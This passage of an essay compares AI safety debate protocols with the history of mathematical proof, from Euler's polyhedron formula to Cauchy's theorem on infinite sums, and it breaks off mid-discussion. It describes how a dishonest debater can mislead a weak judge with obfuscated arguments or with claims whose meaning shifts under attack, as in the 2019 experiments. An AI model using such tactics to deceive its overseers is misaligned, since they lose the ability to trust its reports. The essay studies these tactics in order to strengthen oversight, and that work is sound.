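# What centuries of mathematical proof and refutation suggest about debate protocols

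## Debate protocols and what the history of proof can test

A debate protocol is a set of rules under which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which one is rewarded. The judge may be a person, a group or a program, and is usually weaker than the debaters. AI safety researchers study these protocols because people train AI systems partly by rating what the systems produce, and the ratings become less useful once the work is too hard for people to assess. In a debate, a second system of equal strength searches for flaws, so the judge has less to do.

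Mathematicians have worked under a loosely similar arrangement for centuries. An author publishes a claim with a proof, other mathematicians look for errors, and referees and readers accept or reject the result. Mathematicians found the errors in some false proofs within weeks and in others only after decades. A few proofs are still in dispute. This record is evidence about how easily a capable critic can find the flaw in a wrong argument and show it to somebody else, which every debate protocol depends on.

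### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, sets out the basic game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner using a given instruction, such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In training, a system would play this game against a copy of itself, much as Go programs do.

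Neither debater has to lie, because the rules allow both to give the same answer. The protocol's designers hoped that well-trained debaters would both give the true one. When the answers differ, the debater arguing for the correct answer is called honest and its opponent dishonest, whether or not the opponent knows it is wrong.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an informal example about choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They follow one line of objection and reply through what could be an enormous tree of arguments, rather than listing all the merits of both places. A debater who leaves that line, say by proposing Hawaii, loses.

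Their example of counting prime numbers is more exact. In a small version of it, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one of them must be false. She says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the upper half, where only 11 and 13 are prime. Alice splits that half and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second claim, and Alice says that one prime is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob picks 14 and 15, and Alice has to say which is prime. She chooses 15, and Bob wins because the judge can check that 15 is divisible by 3.

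The judge has checked four additions and one number. The same procedure takes a hundred splits for the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, which are far too many to list. If Alice had said six at the start, she could have given a true count for every range Bob picked, and Bob would have lost at the last number.

Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater rejects the proof and names a lemma on page 1729 as the place where it first goes wrong. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, simple enough for the judge to check without knowing what all the words mean. Requiring the critic to name the first error stops it from dropping one objection and trying another. Irving and colleagues expected this example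 to leave readers uneasy, and they asked whether people are good at checking logical steps in terms they do not understand.

All of this depends on a premise that "AI safety via debate" calls central: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The premise clearly holds for prime counting, since a false total forces a false part at every split and Bob can work out which part it is. The paper treats the premise as an empirical question in any other setting, and its own experiment was a small image-classification game.

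### What the complexity result shows

The theoretical support for the proposal comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In the theoretical version, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If a single AI system can give H evidence to check, such as a completed sudoku grid, H can settle the problems in the class NP, which includes P.

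Now add an opponent. Alice wins on question q if she has an opening statement x such that H rules for her whatever reply y Bob makes:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Longer debates add further alternations of "there is a statement" and "for every reply":

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play settles exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues abbreviate this result as DEBATE = PSPACE. One such problem is working out which side should win a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. To debate it, two perfect players play the game out, and a novice who can count the score learns which side had the winning position.

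A weak judge can, in principle, get right answers to very hard questions by watching one argument between two perfect debaters, but the conditions are severe. The debaters must have unlimited computing power, so that they can find any flaw that exists. The judge can be slow but must never make a mistake. The side with the correct answer has a winning strategy, but a debater has to take that side and play the strategy, so the guarantee doesn't hold if both debaters defend falsehoods. The original paper treats the result as an analogy.

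Unlimited computing power is the condition that matters most when comparing debate with mathematics, because no mathematician has it. The philosopher Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, observed that finding a mistake in an ordinary proof takes as much insight and luck as finding the proof, and that the search sometimes lasts decades or even centuries. This directly challenges the idea that refuting a proof is easier than finding one.

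Later theorists have relaxed some of the conditions. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing time is limited. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, kept the all-powerful debaters and asked how much the judge must read. In one of their procedures, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step that does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has s elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which cover the label of the step Bob names, Alice's result for it, and its two inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. The judge can read this little only if Bob can find the right step.

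Whether real debaters can do that is less certain. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) still thought it unclear whether debate would work when debaters have limited computing power. One obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which has a fatal flaw that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li (2026) has since described a protocol that makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This result holds only for problems that break into parts stably enough that small changes in the probabilities given to the parts don't overturn the conclusion.

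### Proofs and their errors

Two examples illustrate the terms used here. The first is a faulty proof of the theorem that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6. The proof argues that one of the three numbers is a multiple of 3 and two of them are even, so the product is divisible by 2 and by 3, and therefore by 6. The second example is the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards.

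| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | A statement that somebody puts forward as true without a proof | "n² + n + 41 is always prime", from someone who has tried n = 0 to 10 |
| Lemma | A smaller statement that serves as a step towards a theorem | "Of three consecutive whole numbers, one is a multiple of 3" |
| Proof | A chain of steps that is meant to show that a statement must be true | The argument about divisibility by 6, once corrected |
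| Gap | A missing or unjustified step, whether or not anyone can repair it | The move from "divisible by 2 and by 3" to "divisible by 6", with no reason given |
| Local counterexample | An example that shows one step to be false, though the theorem may be true | 1, 2, 3: only one of them is even, yet their product is 6 |
| Global counterexample | An example that shows the theorem itself to be false | n = 40, which gives 1681 = 41 × 41 |
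| Located error | A flaw that somebody has traced to a particular step | "Two of them are even" |

The gap in this proof is harmless, since 2 and 3 have no common factor. The same move fails with 4 and 6, since 12 is divisible by both but not by 24. A reader often cannot tell at first whether a gap is harmless. The false step can be fixed just as easily, by replacing "two" with "at least one", and the theorem still holds.

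Lakatos introduced the distinction between local and global counterexamples in a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom. When a pupil says that he dislikes a lemma and suspects it might fail, the teacher answers, "Suspicion is not criticism", and the pupil then produces an example. A global counterexample is the stronger criticism of a claim, but the critic may learn little about the proof from it. Anyone who tries n = 40 learns that every proof of the prime-number claim must contain an error, but not where the error is. Gregory Currie, writing about Lakatos, describes an awkward case in which the counterexample contradicts none of the steps the author wrote down. The fault then lies in a hidden lemma, an assumption the author never stated, and somebody has to state it before anyone can point to it.

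In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported on debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. Under their rules, an honest debater who knew that the opponent's argument had a flaw but could not say where would lose, because the judge assumed that an argument was correct unless someone pointed out a flaw in it. The researchers were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics and chose physics puzzles instead. Most published proofs fall between the two. They are more exact than an argument about a physics puzzle, but mathematicians write them in prose and rely on the reader to fill in skipped steps.

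### Authors, critics and referees

There is already a literature comparing proof with debate. Dutilh Novaes (2015), in *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, describes a proof as a dialogue between two characters, Prover and Skeptic. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises, then makes statements that are supposed to follow from them. Skeptic can grant the premises, offer a counterexample to a step, or ask for clarification when Prover moves too fast. In a written proof only Prover speaks, because the author has tried to answer Skeptic's objections in advance. But Dutilh Novaes also holds that real mathematicians play these roles in peer review and collaboration.

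In this model, the author of a proof is the debater who defends a claim, the critic is the opposing debater, and the referees and readers together are the judge. Which debater counts as honest depends on whether the question is if the proof works or if the theorem is true. In the example about divisibility by 6, a critic would be right to say that the proof fails but wrong to say that the theorem is false. Historical disputes often mix the two questions, and a mathematician could be right about one and wrong about the other.

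The history of proof is a poor match for debate protocols in several places. A debater has to answer the argument in front of it within a fixed number of turns, while mathematicians choose what to read and have no deadline. They can ignore a paper for good or come back to it after thirty years. An error that lasted thirty years may have been very hard to see, or perhaps nobody looked, and we cannot tell which from the dates alone.

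The judge's role is also less separate in mathematics than in a debate protocol. A referee both searches for errors and rules on the proof, and readers know who wrote it. An author's reputation can lead readers to accept a weak step or ignore a sound objection from an unknown critic. Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry when they asked whether a judge who already believes a false statement would ever let a debater change their mind.

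Mathematical proof and debate protocols also differ in what the two sides want. Dutilh Novaes calls her dialogues "semi-adversarial" because Prover and Skeptic compete over each step but share the aim of finding out whether the conclusion holds. An author who concedes an error can mend the proof and keep the theorem, and may thank the critic. In the 2018 game, a debater who changes their argument loses. The burden of proof differs too. Skeptic can hold up a proof by asking for a clearer explanation, without offering a counterexample, while under the rules of Barnes and colleagues an argument that nobody could fault would have won.

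The largest difference is that an AI debater would be trained over a great many games, with each verdict reinforcing whatever wins, including misleading moves if those win. Mathematicians undergo no comparable training, and one who publishes a false proof usually believes it. The record therefore consists mostly of honest mistakes and contains few arguments designed to resist refutation, so a critic's success against an ordinary error is weak evidence of how the same critic would do against a trained opponent. A critic's failure is stronger evidence. If able critics had years to look and still could not find a flaw that nobody had tried to hide, the premise that refuting is easier than lying is doubtful for arguments of that kind.

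### Five questions for each case

Asking five questions about each dispute reveals these differences and lets us compare disputes. Counting only the errors caught and missed would hide most of the differences.

1. **How long did the error stand?** The time from publication to a public refutation is a rough measure of difficulty, and it means more when many people were reading the proof.
2. **Who found it, and by what means?** A rival who checks every line is doing something like a debater's job. A student who stumbles on a counterexample while working on another problem is not.
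3. **Did anyone locate the error?** Without a location, a critic may be right and still have nothing to show a judge who can check only one step.
4. **Who judged?** The verdict may have come from a journal's referees, a handful of specialists, the whole field or a computer program, and some of these judges understood the subject far less well than the author did.
5. **What ended the dispute?** Possible endings include a retraction, a repair, a new proof by other means, and a formal proof, written out so fully that a computer can check every step. Some disputes simply lapsed when the people who cared about them retired or died.

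## Euler's formula for polyhedra

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces and straight edges. If it has V corners, E edges and F faces, Euler's formula is

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1750, Leonhard Euler noticed that other solids also give 2, and he tested the pattern on prisms, pyramids and other families. He admitted he had no strict proof, but he thought so many successes left no room for doubt.

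The formula fails for some solids that fitted the definitions of the time, and mathematicians argued about those solids for most of the nineteenth century. Lakatos retold this dispute as a discussion in an imaginary classroom, where the pupils repeat arguments that real mathematicians had made and footnotes give the sources. Anyone can count a solid's vertices, edges and faces in a few minutes, but people who agreed on every count still disagreed about whether the formula had failed.

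### Cauchy's proof

Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1811. In the classroom version it has three steps.

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. A cube becomes a network with 8 corners, 12 edges and 5 faces. Since one face has gone, the proof now has to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change. The cube's network needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
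3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Either one edge disappears along with the face, or two edges and a corner do. The total stays the same both times. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the total was 1 all along.

Each step contains an assumption that Cauchy did not defend. In flattening the surface, he assumed that it would lie flat without tearing once one face was removed, which is true of any surface that could be inflated into a ball. In drawing diagonals, he assumed that every new edge would cut a face in two, but an edge from the outer rim of a ring-shaped face to its inner rim leaves the ring in one piece.

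The triangle-removal step assumes that triangles come away in only two patterns. Removing a triangle from the middle of the cube's network takes away no edges or corners, so the total drops by one. The teacher in the dialogue therefore restricts the step to triangles on the boundary. A pupil then removes eight boundary triangles in an order that leaves two separate triangles and a total of 2. A safe order exists for any flat, connected network of triangles without holes, but this needs its own proof.

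Lakatos remarks that these doubts did not occur to Cauchy or to many other excellent mathematicians of the century. In 1890 Ernest de Jonquières still wrote that Cauchy's proof should have ended all indecision in 1811. Euler, however, had noticed a similar difficulty in an earlier proof of his own and gave the proof up when he could not fix it. Simon Lhuilier later repaired Euler's proof with what he called a "trifling observation".

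### Solids that break the formula

Four well-known counterexamples were in print by 1832. A tetrahedron is a pyramid with four triangular faces. The small stellated dodecahedron is a spiky solid whose twelve faces are five-pointed stars that pass through one another. Johannes Kepler drew it in 1619 and named it the urchin.

| Solid | V − E + F | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Lhuilier, 1812–13 |
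| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Lhuilier, 1812–13 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Johann Hessel, 1832 |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | Louis Poinsot, 1809 |

Lhuilier thought of the hollow cube after seeing a friend's mineral collection, in which some transparent crystals had other crystals inside them. Hessel rediscovered it twenty years later, also from crystals, and neither man found it by checking Cauchy's proof line by line.

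Lhuilier published his two examples within two years of the proof, and Poinsot had published his before it, but the examples were slow to become known. According to Lakatos's footnotes, Johann Grunert did not know about the picture frame in 1827, and Poinsot did not know about it in 1858. The delay is better evidence of how few people had read Lhuilier than of how hard the flaw was to find.

The counterexamples also show where Cauchy's proof fails, because anyone can try its steps on a particular solid. Removing one face from the picture frame still leaves a surface that will not lie flat, and removing an outer face from the hollow cube leaves the inner surface closed. The counterexample n = 40 to the prime-number claim shows that the claim is false, but not where an argument for it goes wrong.

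A cylinder is a harder case. If we allow curved faces and edges, it has three faces, two circular edges and no corners, so the total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Without corners it has no diagonals, so the statement "every diagonal adds a face" can't be false for it. The proof also needs an unstated assumption, that diagonals can divide every face into triangles, and a critic has to state it before showing that it is false.

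### Five replies to a counterexample

Lakatos distinguishes five ways of responding to a counterexample, one of which is surrender. When the pupil Gamma sees the hollow cube, he wants the class to scrap the conjecture and start again. This discards a false claim, but also a formula that works for every prism and pyramid, along with anything the proof revealed about why it works.

The opposite response is monster-barring, which means denying that the troublesome object is a polyhedron. Jonquières said that the hollow cube was two polyhedra, since a point moving over one surface could never reach the other. To exclude the picture frame, he said that every point in space must have at least one plane through it that cuts a true polyhedron in a single polygon. The frame fails this test at any point in its opening. Lakatos notes that the test also excludes some solids with no tunnel, and wonders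 whether Jonquières had noticed.

Monster-barring preserves a theorem's wording by narrowing what the theorem covers. Ludwig Schläfli took this furthest in 1852, when he refused to call the urchin a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy Euler's formula. Defining polyhedra that way rules out any counterexample and makes the theorem trivial. *Mathematical Monsters* (2019) compares the tactic to the "no true Scotsman" move, in which a speaker protects a claim about Scotsmen by denying that anyone who doesn't fit it is a true Scotsman.

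However, some definitions that began this way have proved useful. In 1865 August Möbius required exactly two faces to meet at each edge, which excludes the joined tetrahedra because four faces meet at their shared edge. Modern textbooks have kept his definition, usually without mentioning the solids it was meant to exclude. Jonquières went wrong by producing a new definition for each new objection and then presenting it as what "polyhedron" had always meant.

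Exception-barring accepts that the object is a polyhedron and narrows the theorem instead. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) identifies this as the difference between the two methods. A mathematician might claim the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents, hollows or tunnels. The narrower theorem is true, but it leaves out many solids that obey the formula. For example, an L-shaped block is not convex, but it has 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. A mathematician could instead list exceptions as they turn up, but would not know whether the list was complete.

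Monster-adjustment keeps both the object and the formula by describing the object differently. If we count only the parts of the urchin visible from outside, it has 60 triangular faces instead of twelve star-shaped ones, with 90 edges and 32 corners, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. But people had reasons to prefer the stars. Poinsot pointed out that the equation for the side of a regular heptagon also gives the sides of the seven-pointed stars, so they all belong to one family algebraically.

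Lakatos prefers lemma-incorporation, in which the mathematician finds the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and adds it to the theorem as a condition. The formula then holds for any polyhedron whose surface can be stretched flat after one face is removed, and whose faces can each be cut into triangles by diagonals. The theorem again covers the L-shaped block, and its conditions explain why the picture frame is excluded. Lemma-incorporation is possible only after somebody has located the error.

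The improved theorem can still exclude polyhedra that satisfy the formula. Suppose the top and bottom of the picture frame are each one flat ring rather than four mitred pieces. The frame now has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. It violates both conditions but satisfies the formula because the ring-shaped faces cancel the effect of the tunnel.

### Poincaré's algebra

In the 1890s Henri Poincaré replaced the rubber sheet with tables that record which corners belong to which edges, and which edges belong to which faces. Later mathematicians simplified his method by tracking only whether numbers are odd or even, which makes the argument short.

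A loop here is a set of edges such that every corner touches an even number of them. Combining two loops means putting their edges together and deleting any edge that is in both. Loops are independent if none of them can be made by combining some of the others.

Suppose the edges connect all the corners. Connecting them without making a loop takes V − 1 edges. Each remaining edge adds one independent loop, so there are E − V + 1 independent loops.

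The boundary of each face is also a loop. If the faces form a single closed surface, with two faces at each edge, then combining all F boundaries deletes every edge. Any one of the boundaries can therefore be made from the others, which leaves F − 1 independent ones. If every loop can be made from the boundaries of faces, the two numbers must be equal:

E − V + 1 = F − 1, and therefore V − E + F = 2

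For the cube both sides are 5. The picture frame has 32 − 16 + 1 = 17 independent loops, but its faces supply only 15. The two extra loops run around the opening and around one of the bars. Each extra loop lowers the total by one, so the frame's total is 0 instead of 2. The urchin has eight extra loops, so its total is −6.

The theory now includes the counterexamples. It uses the number V − E + F to describe a surface, and 2 is one of the possible values. This version also suits a weak judge much better, since a clerk who could not picture a polyhedron could check the tables and the arithmetic. The clerk still could not tell whether the tables describe everything Euler meant by "polyhedron".

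### How far to trust Lakatos

Lakatos called his dialogue "a sort of rationally reconstructed or 'distilled' history", and the dates in his footnotes show how much he changed the order and timing of events. In the classroom, the urchin appears after Cauchy's proof and three definitions of a polyhedron, but Poinsot had published it two years before the proof. The pupils reply to each other within seconds, whereas Jonquières replied to Lhuilier nearly eighty years later. Historians therefore cannot take the order of the dialogue as the order in which the ideas developed.

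Lakatos partly constructed the orderly sequence from conjecture to refutation to better theorem. No rule made Cauchy answer Lhuilier, and several people repeated discoveries that others had already published. A debate protocol might have sped up the process by forcing mathematicians to answer each other.

In *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics* (1981), the logician Solomon Feferman objected that Lakatos's method fits only a small part of mathematics, and complained that Lakatos "plays only one tune on a single instrument". Feferman points out that Lakatos works through only two cases in detail, Euler's formula and Cauchy's theorem on sums of continuous functions. Lakatos also dates the discovery of his preferred method to 1847, which leaves most of the history of mathematics to be explained in some other way.

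Feferman's examples are persuasive. Mathematicians gave imaginary numbers a rigorous foundation without any counterexample forcing them to. They developed group theory and linear algebra by finding concepts that organised large amounts of existing work. Feferman adds that guessing usually stops once a mathematician has completed a proof, and that Lakatos never says what makes one proof better than another. He thinks that mathematicians share informal standards for an adequate proof, that logic can explain these standards, and that Lakatos relies on them without admitting it.

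Lakatos has a partial defence. He allowed that analysing a proof might not improve it in a mature theory, and claimed only that it always does in young, growing ones. *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?* points to his second kind of counterexample, the "heuristic" counterexample, which is consistent with a theorem but exposes a weakness in it, such as a lack of generality. More of Feferman's cases fit the pattern if these are included. But "counterexample" may then come to mean any reason for dissatisfaction, in which case Lakatos would be stretching his own terms to save his theory.

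Online discussions give some independent evidence that mathematicians use counterexamples a great deal when they talk through a problem. Pease and Martin (2018), in *Automating "human-like" example-use in mathematics*, report that examples were the largest category of comment in one online collaboration. Of the comments about examples, 83% concerned counterexamples or examples whose status was still undecided. A few conversations lasting hours or days cannot show that whole branches of mathematics grow that way, and Feferman's objection to the larger claim stands.

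### What the dispute settled

If a judge in 1813 had been asked whether the formula held for all polyhedra, the right answer would have depended on the definition of a polyhedron. In 1794 Adrien-Marie Legendre had defined one as any solid bounded by plane faces. Under that definition, Lhuilier was right and the hollow cube is a counterexample. The formula holds for every polyhedron under Schläfli's later definition, and Jonquières's definitions fall somewhere between these two.

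Mathematicians converged on a more exact set of statements rather than a yes or a no. These statements give the conditions for a total of 2 and explain the other totals. Lakatos thought that polyhedra at first had little in common except their name, and that centuries of argument gave the classification a real basis. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a post on a mathematics blog, welcomes changes of this kind but doubts that proofs and refutations cause them.

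This result is awkward for debate protocols that make a judge choose between two answers, because the judge cannot reply that the question needs a better definition. Picking Lhuilier makes the formula look like a mistake, while picking Jonquières makes the picture frame look like a trick. Both debaters should have revised their positions, but either verdict would reward one of them for not doing so.

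### Shifting meanings in debate experiments

Barnes and colleagues encountered a deliberate version of monster-barring in their 2019 debates. The dishonest debater would make a claim with two meanings, one that was true but did not support the conclusion and one that supported the conclusion but was false. The debater then defended whichever meaning the opponent was not attacking.

The example is an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The honest debater had to explain this in at most 250 characters to a judge new to the subject,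 and often could not.

A defender of Cauchy could use the same trick with the sentence "every polyhedron lies flat once you remove a face", which is true of ball-like solids but false of solids in general. The defender could use "polyhedron" to mean only ball-like solids when challenged on the flattening, then to mean all solids when claiming the theorem.

A judge can't solve the problem by punishing ambiguity, because honest debaters are also ambiguous when they have so little space. Barnes and colleagues instead proposed cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the original claim. The copy has not seen the later argument, so its answer can't depend on which meaning turns out to be convenient. If copies answer consistently, the honest debater attacks the claim on that meaning. If their answers differ, the honest debater shows the judge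 the contradiction.

They illustrate the method with a count of primes. There are four primes up to 10, but the dishonest debater claims there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is right if the range includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. Under cross-examination, the debater says that "between" means greater than 5 and no more than 10. Only 7 fits, so the second count is wrong. If the debater had included 5, the opponent would have attacked the step that adds the two counts.

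Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory. In the original game, the judge cannot follow a computation whose intermediate states are too long to describe in the transcript, and a dishonest debater can exploit vague descriptions of them. With cross-examination, a debater can ask separate copies of the opponent about single digits of a state and see where their answers conflict. According to Barnes and colleagues, this raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if those solutions are exponentially long. The result assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows. The researchers also suspected that the game had no stable set of best strategies, which could make training erratic.

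Real people cannot be copied, so the researchers suggested using teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room and later returns to answer a question, having seen only the earlier part of the debate. The researchers had not tested this version when they described it.

The method would have worked well against Jonquières. If someone had asked him what counts as a polyhedron before he had heard of the picture frame, he could not later have added a rule about planes and cross-sections and said that he had meant it all along. The teacher in Lakatos's classroom accepts this discipline voluntarily. When his step about boundary triangles fails, he admits that he is replacing it instead of claiming that he meant something else.

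Cauchy is a harder case because he seems never to have imagined a polyhedron with a tunnel, so he may have had no settled view about whether one was possible. Several honest copies of him might have given different answers. A judge who took this inconsistency as a sign of lying would have been wrong, because it would have shown instead that the word "polyhedron" had no exact meaning yet.

Barnes and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by looking for questions with one clearly right answer. Several promising questions still allowed another reasonable answer, and the researchers hoped to fix this by changing how the questions were set up. Euler's question had the same fault, but in 1811 nobody knew enough to see it. The debate rules do allow some repair, because a debater may concede an objection and add it to the argument. This resembles lemma-incorporation, and it would have let Cauchy's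 defender accept the picture frame as a counterexample and state a narrower theorem, provided it still answered the question.

### Proof as a game

In the dialogue between Prover and Skeptic, Dutilh Novaes argues, no step of a correct deduction leaves Skeptic a counterexample, so the whole proof is a winning strategy for Prover whatever outside information Skeptic brings in. Cauchy's proof was not a winning strategy, because Skeptic could bring in a picture frame and ask Prover to flatten it. Jonquières responded by changing what Skeptic was allowed to bring in. A winning strategy therefore depends on both players fixing the meanings of their terms before they start, which they often cannot do in young subjects.

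In *Lakatos-style collaborative mathematics through dialectical, structured and abstract argumentation* (2017), Pease, Lawrence and colleagues turned Lakatos's replies into the rules of a formal game and wrote software to run it. Players can raise counterexamples, exclude them one at a time, bar monsters or adjust them, and either player may attack or defend (*Trial and error mathematics*, 2018). A program turns the moves into a network in which some arguments attack others, then labels each argument by whether it survives.

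The picture frame illustrates how such labels work. The frame attacks the claim that the formula holds for all polyhedra, and the reply that the frame is not a polyhedron attacks the frame. If nobody answers that reply, it is accepted, the counterexample is rejected, and the formula is accepted again. The labels record which arguments answer which, so unanswered monster-barring counts as a success. The 2019 debate rules had the same weakness, since they treated an argument as correct when nobody could fault it.

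Pease and colleagues demonstrated the system on a real mathematical collaboration. This shows that the rules can represent a conversation between mathematicians, but not that they lead people to the truth. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) describes the game as a plausible set of rules for the process, but examines what mathematicians actually say to one another instead.

People doing mathematics together are often much less combative than the game. Pease and Martin studied the first Mini-Polymath project, in which between 81 and 100 people used a blog in 2009 to solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad together. They had to show that a grasshopper could always order jumps of given lengths so that it avoided certain points. The group found a solution after 201 comments, in a little over 29 hours. One participant described a pattern he had hoped would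 always hold and, in the same comment, gave the numbers that refuted it.

In a similar discussion in 2011, someone offered an apparent counterexample involving a triangle with a point at its centre, and added, "I must be missing something here". Another participant corrected the mistake four minutes later. Neither had anything to gain from defending an error, whereas a debate protocol would have rewarded the first person for continuing to defend the counterexample.

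## Two theorems with known counterexamples and no located error

Anyone who tried to flatten Lhuilier's picture frame could see which step of Cauchy's proof about polyhedra had failed. Many counterexamples don't make the error so easy to find. In the two disputes below, mathematicians had a counterexample for about twenty years before anyone published which step was false. One dispute is about another of Cauchy's theorems, on infinite sums, and the other is about a 1991 theorem in topology, the study of properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending.

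### Cauchy's theorem on infinite sums

A function is continuous if small enough changes in x make only small changes in its value, so its graph has no jumps. The sum of any finite number of continuous functions is also continuous. In his 1821 textbook, the *Cours d'Analyse*, Cauchy claimed that the same is true of an infinite series of continuous functions if the series converges, meaning that its running total approaches a definite value at each x.

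Historians still disagree about what he meant, and Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, go through his argument closely. Write s(x) for the whole sum, sₙ(x) for the sum of the first n terms, and rₙ(x) for the remainder. Now move from a point x₀ to a nearby point x₀ + α. The change in the sum has two parts:

s(x₀ + α) − s(x₀) = [sₙ(x₀ + α) − sₙ(x₀)] + [rₙ(x₀ + α) − rₙ(x₀)]

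The first bracket is small because sₙ is a finite sum of continuous functions. Cauchy argued that the second is small because the remainders of a convergent series are small once n is large. He wrote that this second difference "becomes insensible at the same time" as rₙ(x₀). He concluded that the whole sum changes only slightly.

In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel remarked in a footnote that the theorem seemed to have exceptions, and gave one:

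sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is continuous, but the sum jumps at every odd multiple of π. Between −π and π the series adds up to x/2, so the sum approaches π/2 as x increases towards π. At π every term is zero, so the sum is zero. Just past π the sum is about −π/2, and the pattern repeats.

Abel did not say which step of Cauchy's proof was wrong. He kept to power series, whose terms are multiples of 1, x, x² and so on, and gave a separate proof for them. Lakatos would call this exception-barring.

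### The step that fails

The powers of x between 0 and 1 show the fault more simply than Abel's sines. Consider the series

x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + …

Its first n terms add up to xⁿ. If x is less than 1, xⁿ shrinks towards 0, so the sum is 0. At x = 1 every power is 1, so the sum is 1. Each term is continuous, but the sum jumps at x = 1.

The series converges at every x, but it does so more and more slowly as x approaches 1:

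| x | Terms needed before the remainder is smaller than 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |
| 1 | 1 |

Cauchy's proof needs a single n that makes the remainder small at all these points, because the same n appears in both brackets, but no such n exists. If we take x₀ = 1 and choose n = 100 first, then at x = 0.9999 the first bracket is tiny, but the remainder is about −0.99, so the second bracket is not small. If we instead fix x = 0.9999 and then choose n large enough to make the remainder there small, the jump moves to the first bracket, which is close to −1 because sₙ is nearly 0 at 0.9999 and exactly 1 at 1.

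The repair is to require uniform convergence. Ordinary convergence says

∀ε ∀x ∃N ∀n > N: |rₙ(x)| < ε

which means that for every tolerance ε and every point x, there is some N beyond which the remainder at x stays within the tolerance. Uniform convergence moves one symbol:

∀ε ∃N ∀x ∀n > N: |rₙ(x)| < ε

Uniform convergence requires a single N that works for every x. In the game between Prover and Skeptic, Prover names N after Skeptic picks a point if the convergence is ordinary, but before Skeptic picks if it is uniform.

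With this condition the proof works. For any tolerance ε, we can choose n so that the remainder is below ε/3 everywhere. For that n, sₙ is continuous, so a small enough increment α changes it by less than ε/3. The remainders at the two points contribute less than ε/3 each, so the sum changes by less than ε.

The repaired theorem leaves out some series whose sums are continuous. If the first n terms of a series add up to xⁿ − x²ⁿ, the sum is 0 at every point from 0 to 1, and so is continuous there. But each partial sum reaches ¼ somewhere in that interval, so the convergence is not uniform. The repaired version of Euler's formula also left out some polyhedra that satisfy the formula.

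### Two decades with an exception

Philipp Ludwig von Seidel, in Munich, published the missing condition in 1847. He reasoned that if the theorem had exceptions, its proof must contain a hidden assumption, and he searched the proof for it. He found that a series converges arbitrarily slowly near a jump. George Stokes, in Cambridge, independently reached a similar idea at about the same time. Lakatos dated his preferred method to 1847 because of Seidel's paper. Karl Weierstrass had already used uniform convergence in an 1841 manuscript, but the manuscript stayed unpublished until 1894.

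Cauchy returned to the theorem in 1853. His new version requires the sum of the terms from the nth up to any later one to be *toujours* ("always") infinitely small when n is infinitely large. He tested it on the series

sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …
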